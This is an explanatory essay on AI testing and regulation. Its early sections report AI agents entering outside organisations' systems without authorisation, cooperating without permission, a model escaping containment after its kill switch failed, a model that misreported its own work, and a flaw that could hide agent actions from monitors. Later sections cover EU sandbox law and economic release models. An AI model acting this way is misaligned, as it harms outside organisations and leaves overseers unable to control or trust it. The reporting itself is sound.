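OpenAI later dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on confidential information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, wrote that the company had cited his communication with METR, which he considered part of his job. The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»* reports OpenAI's denial that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or to employees speaking out. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but the dispute could discourage other employees from talking to investigators.

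### Other people's systems

Models from developers other than OpenAI also reached real systems during tests. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* adds that Meta has reported similar incidents.

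After the July attack, OpenAI began a wide review of its agents' activity. It expected to take months to analyse about 50 petabytes of data, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). The company says the Hugging Face case is still the most severe it has found.

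Another incident involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that in June OpenAI's agents had entered the country's national health data portal without authorisation. OpenAI started its review only after the Hugging Face attack, so organisations whose systems its agents had entered in the spring and early summer waited weeks or months for an explanation.

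The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, did its own investigation and said in October that OpenAI's agents had made unauthorised test edits, which ordinary readers could not see, and had tried and failed to break into a note-taking tool. According to Cybernews' *Wikimedia uncovers unauthorized activity by OpenAI’s AI agents across its platforms*, the agents also downloaded so much data that they contributed to a partial outage in May. Infostart's *A Wikipédiát is megfúrták az OpenAI elszabadult ügynökei, belepiszkáltak ebbe-abba* (2026) reports only that the downloads may have caused it. Wikimedia's servers were already under heavy pressure from other companies' bots, so both accounts could be right. Selena Deckelmann, Wikimedia's head of product and technology, said that OpenAI admits its agents are unpredictable but must also accept responsibility for preventing and monitoring the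 risks.

Agents took 53 images that users had uploaded to ChatGPT and posted them on outside hosting sites, where anyone with the link could open them. Most have since been taken down. Sözcü reports that OpenAI could not notify the users because it had removed the information linking the images to their accounts. Removing it was a sensible way to protect their privacy, but it also left OpenAI unable to warn them or offer a remedy. Mollen raised this difficulty about experiments whose subjects nobody can identify.

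### The pauses, and whether they ended

OpenAI reacted to the July attack much faster than Boeing reacted to the first 737 MAX crash. It immediately stopped its most advanced models from running code in its research clusters. It then announced, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, an automatic system scores a model's attempts at tasks. The company's largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August, when OpenAI published its account of the attack.

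Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August post "Improving our alignment and security efforts". It also delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that this delay was unrelated to any safety incident.

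OpenAI's new controls soon failed. On 20 September, a research model in training gained limited internet access and queried a public chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch also failed. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The Insider dates the pause to 28 September and attributes it to agents' behaviour on US government websites, but training resumed on 1 October, which fits the earlier date.

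During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its rebuilt test environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). They also found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many web services use, and its maintainers have released a corrected version. The article also reports that METR and Redwood found further weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups have not verified this.

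The company also made a separate decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its flagship model. GPT-6.1 Astra was not among the models whose training it had paused. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done. The model also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside services when that might be unsafe. OpenAI found these faults in internal tests less than a month after it released GPT-6 Astra. It hopes to train further models from the same base. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, still cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company has held back.

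### Lessons or luck

One can reasonably argue that the system worked. Hugging Face stopped the attack within days, the known data losses were limited, and OpenAI published a long account of its own mistakes. OpenAI now monitors all training and evaluation in which its more capable models use tools. Some of the lessons were also new, such as OpenAI's finding that training agents to cooperate had probably led other agents to cooperate without permission. A test of a single agent would not have shown this.

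The organisations that bore the risk had not agreed to it, and most did not know that a test was under way. Hugging Face had to contain and reconstruct the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, and Wikimedia had to search its own records. eWeek reports that OpenAI's added monitoring raises computing overhead during development by 20%. OpenAI had avoided some of that overhead by leaving its monitors off these tests, while outsiders were exposed to a risk that the monitors could have reduced.

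Luck also limited the damage. The agents had enough access to do far more harm, but they were looking for test answers. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. OpenAI found that some agents refused to join in and that a few took steps to stop the transfer of private data. The models' training may partly explain this restraint, but OpenAI had not tested whether the restraint would hold in these conditions. Agents whose task rewarded deleting files could have deleted them on the same servers.

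Most of the protections that OpenAI now cites already existed in July. In a test OpenAI designed after the attack, the instructions and software used with the public version of ChatGPT made agents more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure. OpenAI could have run the same comparison before the ExploitGym tests. The September exercise, in which agents attacked OpenAI's own defences, also produced useful knowledge, with no reported harm to outsiders. OpenAI could have learned most of what the incidents taught without harming outsiders.

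### Safety cases before training

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to complete structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally, these documents would form a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested using it during AI development as well as at release. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make models harder to predict than an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

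Under the guidelines, the training team must explain how it will discourage bad behaviour, contain the model and monitor it. Another employee then writes a dissent that looks for weaknesses in the team's argument, and the team must respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, training must also stop automatically if nobody answers a priority alert in time, and the company must be ready to halt every affected run if a newly discovered flaw undermines the team's argument. The company must also notify affected outsiders as soon as possible.

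In iterative deployment, developers expose people to a technology first and gather much of the evidence afterwards. Like pre-market approval, a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer before exposure begins. It also applies earlier than most approval rules, because the hazard in July came from making and testing the model. The developer can still use what it learns from one run to strengthen the safety case for the next.

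The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards before release as well as after for any model that reached the "Critical" level. This rule left a gap because OpenAI first had to find out whether a model was Critical, and it did so partly through tests like ExploitGym, which it ran with the safeguards off. It did not place any model at that level until September. The new guidelines close much of this gap by requiring an argument for every frontier run, although The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model.

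In November, OpenAI began to enforce part of the scheme through software. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), every research job that involves agents must now belong to an approved safety case. A central system called Control Room can cut off a job's access to the model within 35 seconds, and it blocks all such jobs if it fails. OpenAI also says it now trains its frontier models without live internet access and no longer relies on containment alone. Researchers quoted in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) had warned that better security controls would not be enough as agents become more capable.

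In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) doubts that safety cases can do this job. He objects that checks on release come too late, since a company can cause harm earlier, for example if someone steals its methods. OpenAI's guidelines partly answer this because they apply during training. His second objection, which is harder to answer, is that nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a model capable of serious harm is safe, so reviewers will have to rely on judgement while under heavy commercial pressure to approve. The safety case could then become a formality for a run that would have gone ahead anyway. In OpenAI's scheme, the company's own executives hold the vetoes, and they have to weigh the danger to outsiders against the cost of delay to their company.

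OpenAI itself has complained about that cost. On 30 November, it proposed that all leading developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). It argued that common standards would let a company be cautious without losing ground to its rivals, and cited its September pause as an example. InfoCom reports that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments should play.

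## Laws that allow testing on the public under conditions

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets companies test certain unfinished AI systems on real people if they accept supervision and a time limit and, in most cases, get those people's consent first. Under Articles 57 to 61, companies can run these tests either inside or outside a regulatory sandbox.

### Inside the sandbox

In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets a firm try a product under supervision, with limits on time, scale or users. Under Article 57 of the EU AI Act, the firm and the regulator agree on a plan before the product goes on sale. The regulator advises the firm on how to comply with the law, and can suspend the test temporarily or permanently if there is no adequate way to reduce a risk. It then writes an exit report on the activities and their results. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a guide from Germany's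 Bundesnetzagentur, says sandboxes are meant to speed up access to the market, especially for small firms.

Article 58 leaves many practical details to further rules from the European Commission. Article 59 lets participants reuse personal data collected for another purpose to develop certain systems in the public interest. WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024) describes one condition as particularly challenging: the processing must not lead to decisions affecting the people the data describe.

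A firm in the sandbox must still comply with the AI Act and remains liable for damage to third parties. But authorities cannot fine it for breaking the Act if it follows the plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith, according to the text of Article 57 reproduced by activeMind.legal.

### A recruitment tool on trial

Article 60 of the EU AI Act allows companies to test high-risk systems outside a regulatory sandbox. "High-risk" is the Act's term for AI used in sensitive areas such as recruitment, education and critical infrastructure. Recital 141 explains the main safeguards, which Articles 60 and 61 turn into conditions. A software company that met these conditions could, for example, test its applicant-ranking tool at a hospital that agreed to use it while hiring nurses.

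| Condition | What it means for the recruitment tool |
|---|---|
| Approved plan | The company sends a testing plan to the national authority. Silence for 30 days counts as approval, unless national law rules that out. |
| Registration | The company enters the test in an EU database under a unique number. |
| Time limit | The test lasts no more than six months. The company can extend it by up to six more if it explains why. |
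| Vulnerable people | The company protects applicants who are vulnerable because of their age or a disability. |
| Informed consent | Applicants learn the purpose, conditions and expected length of the test, and agree before the tool ranks them. |
| Oversight | A written agreement divides the work between company and hospital, and qualified staff at both supervise the test. |
| Withdrawal | Applicants can leave at any time without giving a reason or suffering for it, and can have their data deleted. |
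| Reversal | The hospital must be able to reverse and disregard the tool's rankings. |
| Incidents and liability | The company reports serious incidents, suspends the test if it cannot reduce the danger, and is liable for damage. |

These conditions cover much of what van de Poel asked for, including the power to stop a test. They do not require tests to grow in stages, as drug trials do, or limit the number of participants, although the plan has to describe the population. By default, only the authorities and the Commission can read the registration, so a nurses' union could not look up which hospitals were testing such tools.

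Article 61, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*, requires consent to be "freely-given". An applicant who badly needs the job may not believe that refusing is safe. The hospital could make refusal safer by hiding applicants' decisions from its recruiters.

Reversal is harder. If the tool ranks a good nurse last and the hospital hires somebody else, she can have the ranking disregarded, but the job is already filled. One solution is for recruiters to decide before they see the ranking, so that nobody loses a job because of an unproven tool. This test would show whether the tool agrees with experienced recruiters, but not how recruiters behave once they rely on it. They might stop reading applications carefully, much as Uber's operator stopped watching the road.

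### Why a chatbot launch falls outside

The public launch of a general-purpose chatbot does not have to meet these conditions, because Article 60 covers only tests done before a product goes on the market. Chatbots are also not usually high-risk systems. Smuha explains in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that the Act sets transparency duties for chatbots and treats general-purpose models as a separate category.

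Developers of the most capable models must also, among other things, evaluate them and report serious incidents. But they do not have to get users' consent to a test, end the release after six months or make its effects reversible. The company testing its tool on a few hundred nurses would have to meet conditions that would not apply to OpenAI if it sent hundreds of millions of people another update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic.

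This makes some sense, because a ranking directly affects who gets a job and applicants cannot choose how a hospital recruits, whereas people can choose whether to open a chatbot. But the Act sorts tests by the system's purpose, not by how many people it will reach or how well anyone understands its effects. That suits a recruitment tool better than a chatbot, which has no single purpose.

### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

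*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended these rules in July 2026. Member states now have until 2 August 2027, a year longer than before, to get at least one national sandbox running. They may share one, so there could be fewer than 27 sandboxes even if every state complies. Some countries started early, including Spain, which selected 12 high-risk systems for a pilot in April 2025.

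The Omnibus also lets the EU's AI Office open its own sandbox, mainly for systems whose makers also developed the general-purpose model they run on. A company like OpenAI could apply to test a new chatbot there, but it doesn't have to, and smaller firms have priority.

Another change postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, these duties apply to recruitment tools from 2 December 2027. Until then, the software company could sell its tool to hospitals without meeting them, though data protection and discrimination law would still apply. The delay gives the company less reason to run a supervised test first.

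Article 60 now extends to AI in products such as medical devices and toys. A new Article 60a lets member states allow road, rail, sea and air tests of AI in vehicles and other transport products. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the new testing and sandbox provisions.

*Article 60a* requires states to adopt most of the conditions in Article 60, including consent, oversight and the time limit, but it omits the requirement that outputs can be reversed and disregarded. The omission is realistic, since nobody can reverse a collision, but it removes the requirement from the tests most likely to cause permanent physical harm. Consent does not make up for this omission, because the Act defines a test subject as a person who participates in the test, and it is far from clear that a pedestrian crossing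 in front of a test car does.

### Waivers and audits in the United States

A bill in the US Congress would go further than the European sandbox by suspending the rules themselves. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025, and it has not become law. It would let AI companies apply to have federal regulations waived or modified for two years at a time, up to ten years in total, under a programme run by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Applicants would have to describe the risks and how they planned to reduce them.

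Cruz argues that rules written before modern AI hold back useful products, and that the waivers would show Congress which rules to change. Some rules surely do assume that a human is doing the work. Public Citizen, a consumer group, objects that the bill would make Americans test subjects. A waiver can also show Congress whether a rule is needed only if someone measures the harm the rule was meant to prevent, and a company that hopes to make its waiver permanent has little reason to look for that harm.

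Illinois takes nearly the opposite approach in SB 315, which requires large AI developers to undergo outside audits from 2028. Audits are useful because someone other than the developer checks the developer's claims. California's regulators needed such a check when Cruise left the dragging out of its account. However, an audit does not permit or forbid a test on the public.

The usual objections to AI audits are that auditors lack settled standards, that differing state laws add paperwork, and that an auditor chosen and paid by the developer may be reluctant to lose a client. The lack of standards is the most serious, because an auditor can confirm that a company followed its safety plan without knowing whether the plan was any good, much as happened with the 737 MAX. The audits are not due until 2028, so nobody knows yet what problems they will catch.

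### What sandboxes have taught regulators

The British Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) launched the first regulatory sandbox, for financial technology, in 2015. This sandbox has produced the most evidence. In a 2017 review, the FCA reported that about 90% of the firms that completed tests in the first group were moving towards a wider launch. In a study for the Bank for International Settlements, Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found that firms raised about 15% more capital in the two years after entering the sandbox.

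Both results show that the sandbox helped firms, but not that the FCA learned how to write better rules. Investors may simply have treated admission as a seal of approval. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) lists better policy among the benefits of sandboxes, and cites an OECD report for the claim that they may help regulators and new firms talk to each other. That is plausible, but stronger evidence of better policy would be a rule that a regulator changed because of a test, followed by a drop in harm or cost. In Spain, the authorities have at least drawn on the pilot to write guides that other firms can use to comply with the AI Act.

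Sandboxes will probably be harder to run for AI than for finance. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) points to AI's much broader range of risks and identifies three challenges for the European scheme: giving authorities enough capacity, coordinating them, and attracting companies. The need to attract companies works against the other aims, because regulators who ask hard questions may get few applicants, and an empty sandbox makes them look as if they have failed.

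This pressure can lead to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it supervises. The AI Act may slightly encourage capture, because the paragraph that empowers authorities to suspend a test also requires them to use their discretion "with the objective of supporting innovation" (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*). In *Who Foots the Bill?*, Tran warns of "sandbox shopping", where firms pick the country with the loosest terms and countries loosen their terms to compete. Common EU rules should limit this within Europe, but they do not stop a firm from testing elsewhere.

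Tran's main concern is compensation. Someone who sues for negligence often has to show that the firm broke a duty, which is difficult if a regulator had relaxed the duty or approved what the firm did. She argues that the state shares responsibility for the experiment and should therefore pay victims without requiring proof of fault, as some countries do for vaccine injuries. Her argument applies more strongly to a waiver scheme like Cruz's than to the European sandbox, which keeps the duties in place. State compensation might make firms less careful, unless they had to help fund it according to the risks they created.

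Even an honest regulator may learn little from a small test. Suppose 30 disabled nurses apply to the hospital, and the tool shortlists 20% of other applicants but 10% of disabled ones. On average, it would shortlist three of the 30 instead of six. But a tool that shortlisted disabled applicants at the same 20% rate would also pick three or fewer about one time in eight, so the hospital could not confidently tell a biased tool from a fair one.

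A trial at one hospital would not reveal other effects, however many people applied. Suppose recruiters at ten hospitals each wrongly reject a good nurse 20% of the time, independently. Her chance of being rejected by all ten is about one in ten million. If all ten hospitals instead use the same tool, which wrongly rejects 20% of good nurses and gives the same result each time it reads an application, her chance is 20%. A trial at a single hospital would find a 20% error rate in both cases.

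### Different rules for the same experiment

Outside the few kinds of test that Article 60 covers, people's protection depends largely on who runs the experiment. A university researcher usually needs an ethics committee's approval to experiment on people, while a company or police force can often run a similar trial with only its own internal checks. *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology* (Mollen, 2024), an article from Delft University of Technology, argues that this difference is unjustified.

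Mollen considers four reasons for the difference and rejects three outright. Commercial trials are not reliably safer than academic ones, as Uber's fatal test showed. Both kinds take place in the same streets and on the same websites. Their aims overlap, since universities help to develop products and companies study social problems. The fourth reason is that scientists have special professional duties. Mollen is less certain about this one, but he doubts that the public should get less protection merely because one profession accepted such duties earlier than another.

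Researchers could also use this gap to avoid review. In a study published in 2014, Facebook changed how many positive or negative posts some users saw, without their knowledge, to see whether this affected the mood of their own posts. Researchers at Cornell University worked on the results, but the university's review board decided that it had nothing to review because Facebook had already collected the data. Mollen does not accuse the researchers of planning this, but points out that others could deliberately avoid review in the same way.

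He admits that equal treatment could also mean weaker rules for universities, and that there is little evidence that ethics review prevents harm. Anyone who wants to extend the rules to companies needs to answer the first point. Equal rules would also be hard to apply where researchers cannot identify the people affected, the difficulty Mollen raises in his later thesis. Unlike the hospital, which can ask each applicant, a city testing cameras on a shopping street cannot ask everyone who walks past.

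An academic experiment on Reddit shows that university rules can fail too. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, studied 1,532 comments later released from the experiment. For each post, language models wrote 16 possible replies, AI ranked them, and the top-ranked reply was posted after a random delay. Some replies were tailored to the user's gender, age, ethnicity and politics, as guessed by a model from earlier posts. In about 43% of the comments, the AI claimed an identity or experience of its own, and some accounts posed as trauma counsellors or survivors.

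Jaidka and Ahmed's chronology shows that the experiment ended before the protest began, although their own summary, like many accounts, says that protest stopped it. The researchers told the forum's moderators on 17 March, after they had finished, and users found out on 26 April. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The protest led to the withdrawal of the draft paper, and the university formally warned the lead researcher, but the protest came too late for anyone to refuse to take part or to drop out.

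Mollen describes proper ethics regulation as mandatory, imposed from outside, and able to decide whether research goes ahead. A university ethics committee reviewed the Zurich project, but its advice was not binding, so the review did not meet the last of these conditions. In most countries, a company running the same experiment on its own platform would have needed no ethics review. Article 60 would not normally have applied to the experiment either, because a program that argues with strangers is not usually a high-risk system. The Act's transparency rules now require telling people when they are talking to an AI, which would have prohibited the deception but not the experiment itself.

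The forum's moderators pointed to a less intrusive method that OpenAI had used to test how persuasive its models were. The models answered posts downloaded from the forum, and human evaluators judged the replies. This method cannot show how somebody reacts in a live argument with a supposed trauma counsellor, but the evaluators knew they were taking part.

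## Economic models of releasing in order to learn

Even when a law requires a test to be small and supervised, somebody has to decide how many people it should reach and when a wider release is worth the risk. Economists have built models of that decision. Some support releasing faster and others support waiting, mainly because they start from different assumptions about how people discover harm and whether they can undo it.

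### The value of keeping a choice open

In separate 1974 papers, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and Claude Henry, showed that waiting can be valuable when a choice is irreversible and better information is on its way. Arrow and Fisher were writing about the development of natural areas. A government can put off building a dam until next year, but it cannot get the valley back once it has flooded it. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

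Suppose a new technology would bring benefits worth 10 in its first year, and at the end of that year everyone will learn whether it is safe. If it is safe, its later benefits are worth 100. If it is harmful, its later harms amount to 80. The two outcomes are equally likely.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Release now, with no way to withdraw | 10 + (0.5 × 100) − (0.5 × 80) = 20 |
| Wait a year, then release only if it is safe | 0.5 × 100 = 50 |
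| Release now, and withdraw if it is harmful | 10 + (0.5 × 100) = 60 |

Waiting is worth 30 more than an irreversible release now, because society gives up 10 but avoids an expected loss of 40. Under a simple cost-benefit test, society would release now, because the net benefit of 20 is above zero. Waiting is better even if society is not averse to risk. If society can withdraw the technology, it has no reason to wait.

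Waiting is valuable only if somebody learns something in the meantime. If nobody studied the technology during the year, society would face the same gamble a year later, having lost 10 by waiting. Nobody used New York City's ban on leaded petrol, for example, to study the fuel's effects.

### Acemoglu and Lensman's adoption rule

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) apply this reasoning to a technology that could spread through the whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Sectors then want to switch back, but some cannot. In one of their examples, it may be impossible to remove chatbots from secondary education even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

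A sector should adopt the new technology if:

αQN − QO > μλη[QO/(ρ − gO) − (α − δ)QN/(ρ − gN)]

The left side is the immediate gain from switching, and the right side is the expected loss from a disaster that leaves the sector stuck. The table defines the symbols and gives values for a worked example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| QO | Quality of the old technology, which equals the sector's yearly output with it | 1 |
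| QN | Quality of the new technology | 1.1 |
| α | How well the new technology suits the sector | 1 |
| δ | Yearly damage after a disaster, per unit of QN | 1.5 |
| ρ | Discount rate, or how much less people value a benefit for each year they wait | 5% |
| gO, gN | Yearly growth in the quality of the old and new technologies | 1%, 3% |
| μ | Current probability that the technology will cause a disaster | 10% |
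| λ | Yearly rate at which the disaster arrives, if there is going to be one | 0.1, or after ten years on average |
| η | Chance that the sector cannot switch back | 10% or 50% |

The gain is (1 × 1.1) − 1 = 0.1. The first term in the brackets is 1/0.04 = 25, the present value of all the output the old technology would have produced, which a stuck sector loses. The second term is −0.5 × 1.1/0.02 = −27.5. It is negative because the new technology now does damage worth more than its output, so subtracting it raises the loss to 52.5. Multiplying by μ, λ and η gives an expected loss of 0.525η.

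If the chance of being stuck is 10%, the expected loss is 0.0525, which is less than the gain of 0.1, so the sector should adopt the technology. If the chance is 50%, the expected loss is 0.2625 and the sector should wait, even though the technology is just as productive and no more likely to cause a disaster. The sector should wait if the chance of being stuck is above about 19%.

The delay is temporary if no disaster occurs. After four years without one, the probability that a disaster is coming has fallen from 10% to about 7%, and the new technology's advantage over the old one has grown. At that point, even the sector with a 50% chance of being stuck should adopt.

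Firms will often adopt a technology sooner than is best for society, because they bear only part of the damage. Suppose the chance of being stuck is 30%. The expected loss to society is 0.1575, so the sector should wait. But if the firm bears damage of 1 per unit instead of the full 1.5, its own expected loss is 0.075, and it adopts. A tax of 0.0825 a year on using the technology would make up the difference. But each sector would need its own rate, and a regulator would need to know the damage in detail to set it.

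A single tax rate for all sectors could not correct the order in which they adopt a technology. AI-generated disinformation, for example, might be profitable for social media companies but disastrous for democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date, while letting the others decide for themselves. They call this a regulatory sandbox, although it has little in common with the supervised trials that term usually describes.

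### Why faster progress can justify waiting

Counterintuitively, it can be better to adopt a technology more slowly when it improves faster. In the worked example, raising the new technology's growth rate from 3% to 4.5% leaves the immediate gain at 0.1 for the sector with a 10% chance of being stuck. But the second term in the brackets becomes −0.5 × 1.1/0.005 = −110, and the expected loss rises from 0.0525 to 0.135. The sector should now wait, because the expected loss exceeds the gain.

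Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for adopting a faster-growing technology more slowly. First, misuse does more damage as a technology becomes more capable, so the potential damage grows faster when the technology does. Second, when most of the benefits lie far in the future, a short delay loses only a small part of them. In their own illustration, which uses different values, the best path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

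The result has limits, because faster growth also widens the new technology's lead, which can speed up adoption at first. In the summary of the published version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) add that the damage must be large for the result to hold. If a sector is still better off with the new technology after a disaster, faster growth can favour adopting it.

Two assumptions may also make the case for waiting look stronger than it is. The first is that the new technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it, so a sector that waits can later adopt a much better version. If developers need users to improve their products, waiting also slows that improvement. The second is that a stuck sector stays stuck forever, with damage that keeps growing. If people could eventually repair the damage or find a way out, the expected loss would be smaller. The figures of 40 and 60 years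 are therefore useful for showing which way growth shifts the decision, but not for choosing a date.

### Learning from time or from use

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns at the same speed whether it adopts the technology everywhere or nowhere. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that there will not be one, however widely the technology is used. Much of the case for delay depends on this assumption, because a sector that waits gets the information without taking the risk. They defend it as a simplification, and argue that people can gradually recognise many possible misuses before a technology is in full use.

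A quiet year is evidence of safety only if harm would have appeared by then and somebody would have noticed it. Leaded petrol had about forty quiet years, largely because almost nobody outside Kehoe's laboratory was looking for harm. A regulator who mechanically counted each quiet year as evidence of safety would have grown steadily more confident in leaded petrol.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, that people learn about harm only by using the technology. His model has two periods. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that adopts it, so 30% adoption gives a 30% chance and full adoption makes discovery certain.

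Suppose that in each period full adoption brings a benefit of 1 and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 4. Society values the second period at 90% of the first. Without learning, adoption breaks even when the probability of harm is 25%. At 26%, the first period has an expected loss of 0.04. But full adoption reveals whether the technology is safe, and if society can withdraw a harmful one, it has a 74% chance of enjoying the second period's benefit. That chance is worth 0.9 × 0.74 = 0.666, which outweighs the loss. With the option to withdraw, society should adopt fully at any probability of harm below about 39%.

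If adoption is irreversible, Gans's welfare equations imply that the prospect of learning can increase adoption when harm is more likely and reduce it when harm is less likely. At a 26% probability of harm, society should adopt in about 47% of the economy, whereas without learning it would not adopt at all. At 20%, it should adopt in about 69%, whereas without learning it would adopt everywhere. Two of the formulas Gans derives from these equations in the January 2024 manuscript contain slips, but the equations themselves are consistent.

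Gans's summary of his results shows how they fit with those of Acemoglu and Lensman. Each entry in the summary compares first-period adoption with what the same decision-maker would choose if learning were impossible.

| How society learns | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist |
| From time or laboratory work | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

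Acemoglu and Lensman's argument for delay applies to the bottom right of the table, and the usual defence of iterative deployment applies to the top left. A hosted chatbot is close to the top left, while an open-weight model is in the right-hand column because its maker cannot recall it. The same company can therefore have good reason to release one product quickly and delay another.

Gans accepts that laboratory work would often be the cheapest way to learn, but thinks it can miss how people's behaviour changes. A test might show that a chatbot makes schoolwork harder to assess and demotivates pupils, but not how teaching would later adapt. He also recommends public funding for alternative kinds of AI, so that regulators have something to switch to if the dominant kind proves harmful. Collingridge wanted to keep several technical options available for the same reason.

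The weak point in his model is the link between learning and scale. If the chance of finding a fault rises in proportion to the number of users, only a full release makes discovery certain. But a release to 1% of ChatGPT's users would probably have been enough to expose the sycophancy of April 2025. When developers can learn nearly as much from a small release as from a large one, learning from use does not justify releasing to everyone.

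### Test, then approve or withdraw

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint that has not been through peer review, let the size of the test vary. A test on μ1 users produces useful information with probability:

(μ1/κ)^α

Here μ1 is the number of people in the test, κ is the smallest number that guarantees a result, and α is a number between 0 and 1, with lower values meaning that a small test reveals more. Suppose κ is one million and the test has 10,000 users, or 1% of that. If α is 0.5, the chance of learning something is 10%. If α is 0.1, it is about 63%. Because α is below 1, the first few testers always add the most information. Testing on some people is therefore always worthwhile when the risk is too high for a full release and the developer can withdraw the product.

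Developers will usually want a larger test than society does. They ignore most of the harm to other people, and Guerreiro and colleagues assume they also expect less harm. With α at 0.5, a developer that sees twice as much value in testing, relative to its cost, would choose four times as many testers. A developer that bears none of the harm to outsiders would skip the limited test and release to everyone, provided customers were willing to pay.

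Economists' standard remedy is a tax equal to the harm, or full legal liability for it. Suppose a product would earn its developer 5 million but might do 100 million of harm. The regulator puts the chance of harm at 10%, so it expects a loss of 10 million. The developer thinks the chance is only 1%, expects to pay 1 million in damages, and releases the product. Liability works here only if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk, and it works even less well if the developer could not pay 100 million.

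The regulator could instead tax the developer before release for the harm the regulator expects. This corrects for the developer's optimism about immediate harm, but an optimistic developer also expects the test to go well and lead to profitable sales, so it still tests on too many people. Correcting for that would require a different tax for each developer, based on its private beliefs. If the regulator asked about those beliefs, developers would pretend to be more worried than they were to pay less.

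Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose a two-stage rule. In the first stage, the regulator allows a full release if the expected harm is low enough, and otherwise limits the test to the number of people it thinks best. Developers at least as optimistic as the regulator will want to test on as many people as it allows, so the regulator does not need to know their beliefs. In the second stage, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to approve the product or order its withdrawal. Guerreiro and colleagues see the EU's sandbox rules as a similar approach, and cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview as an example of a voluntary limit.

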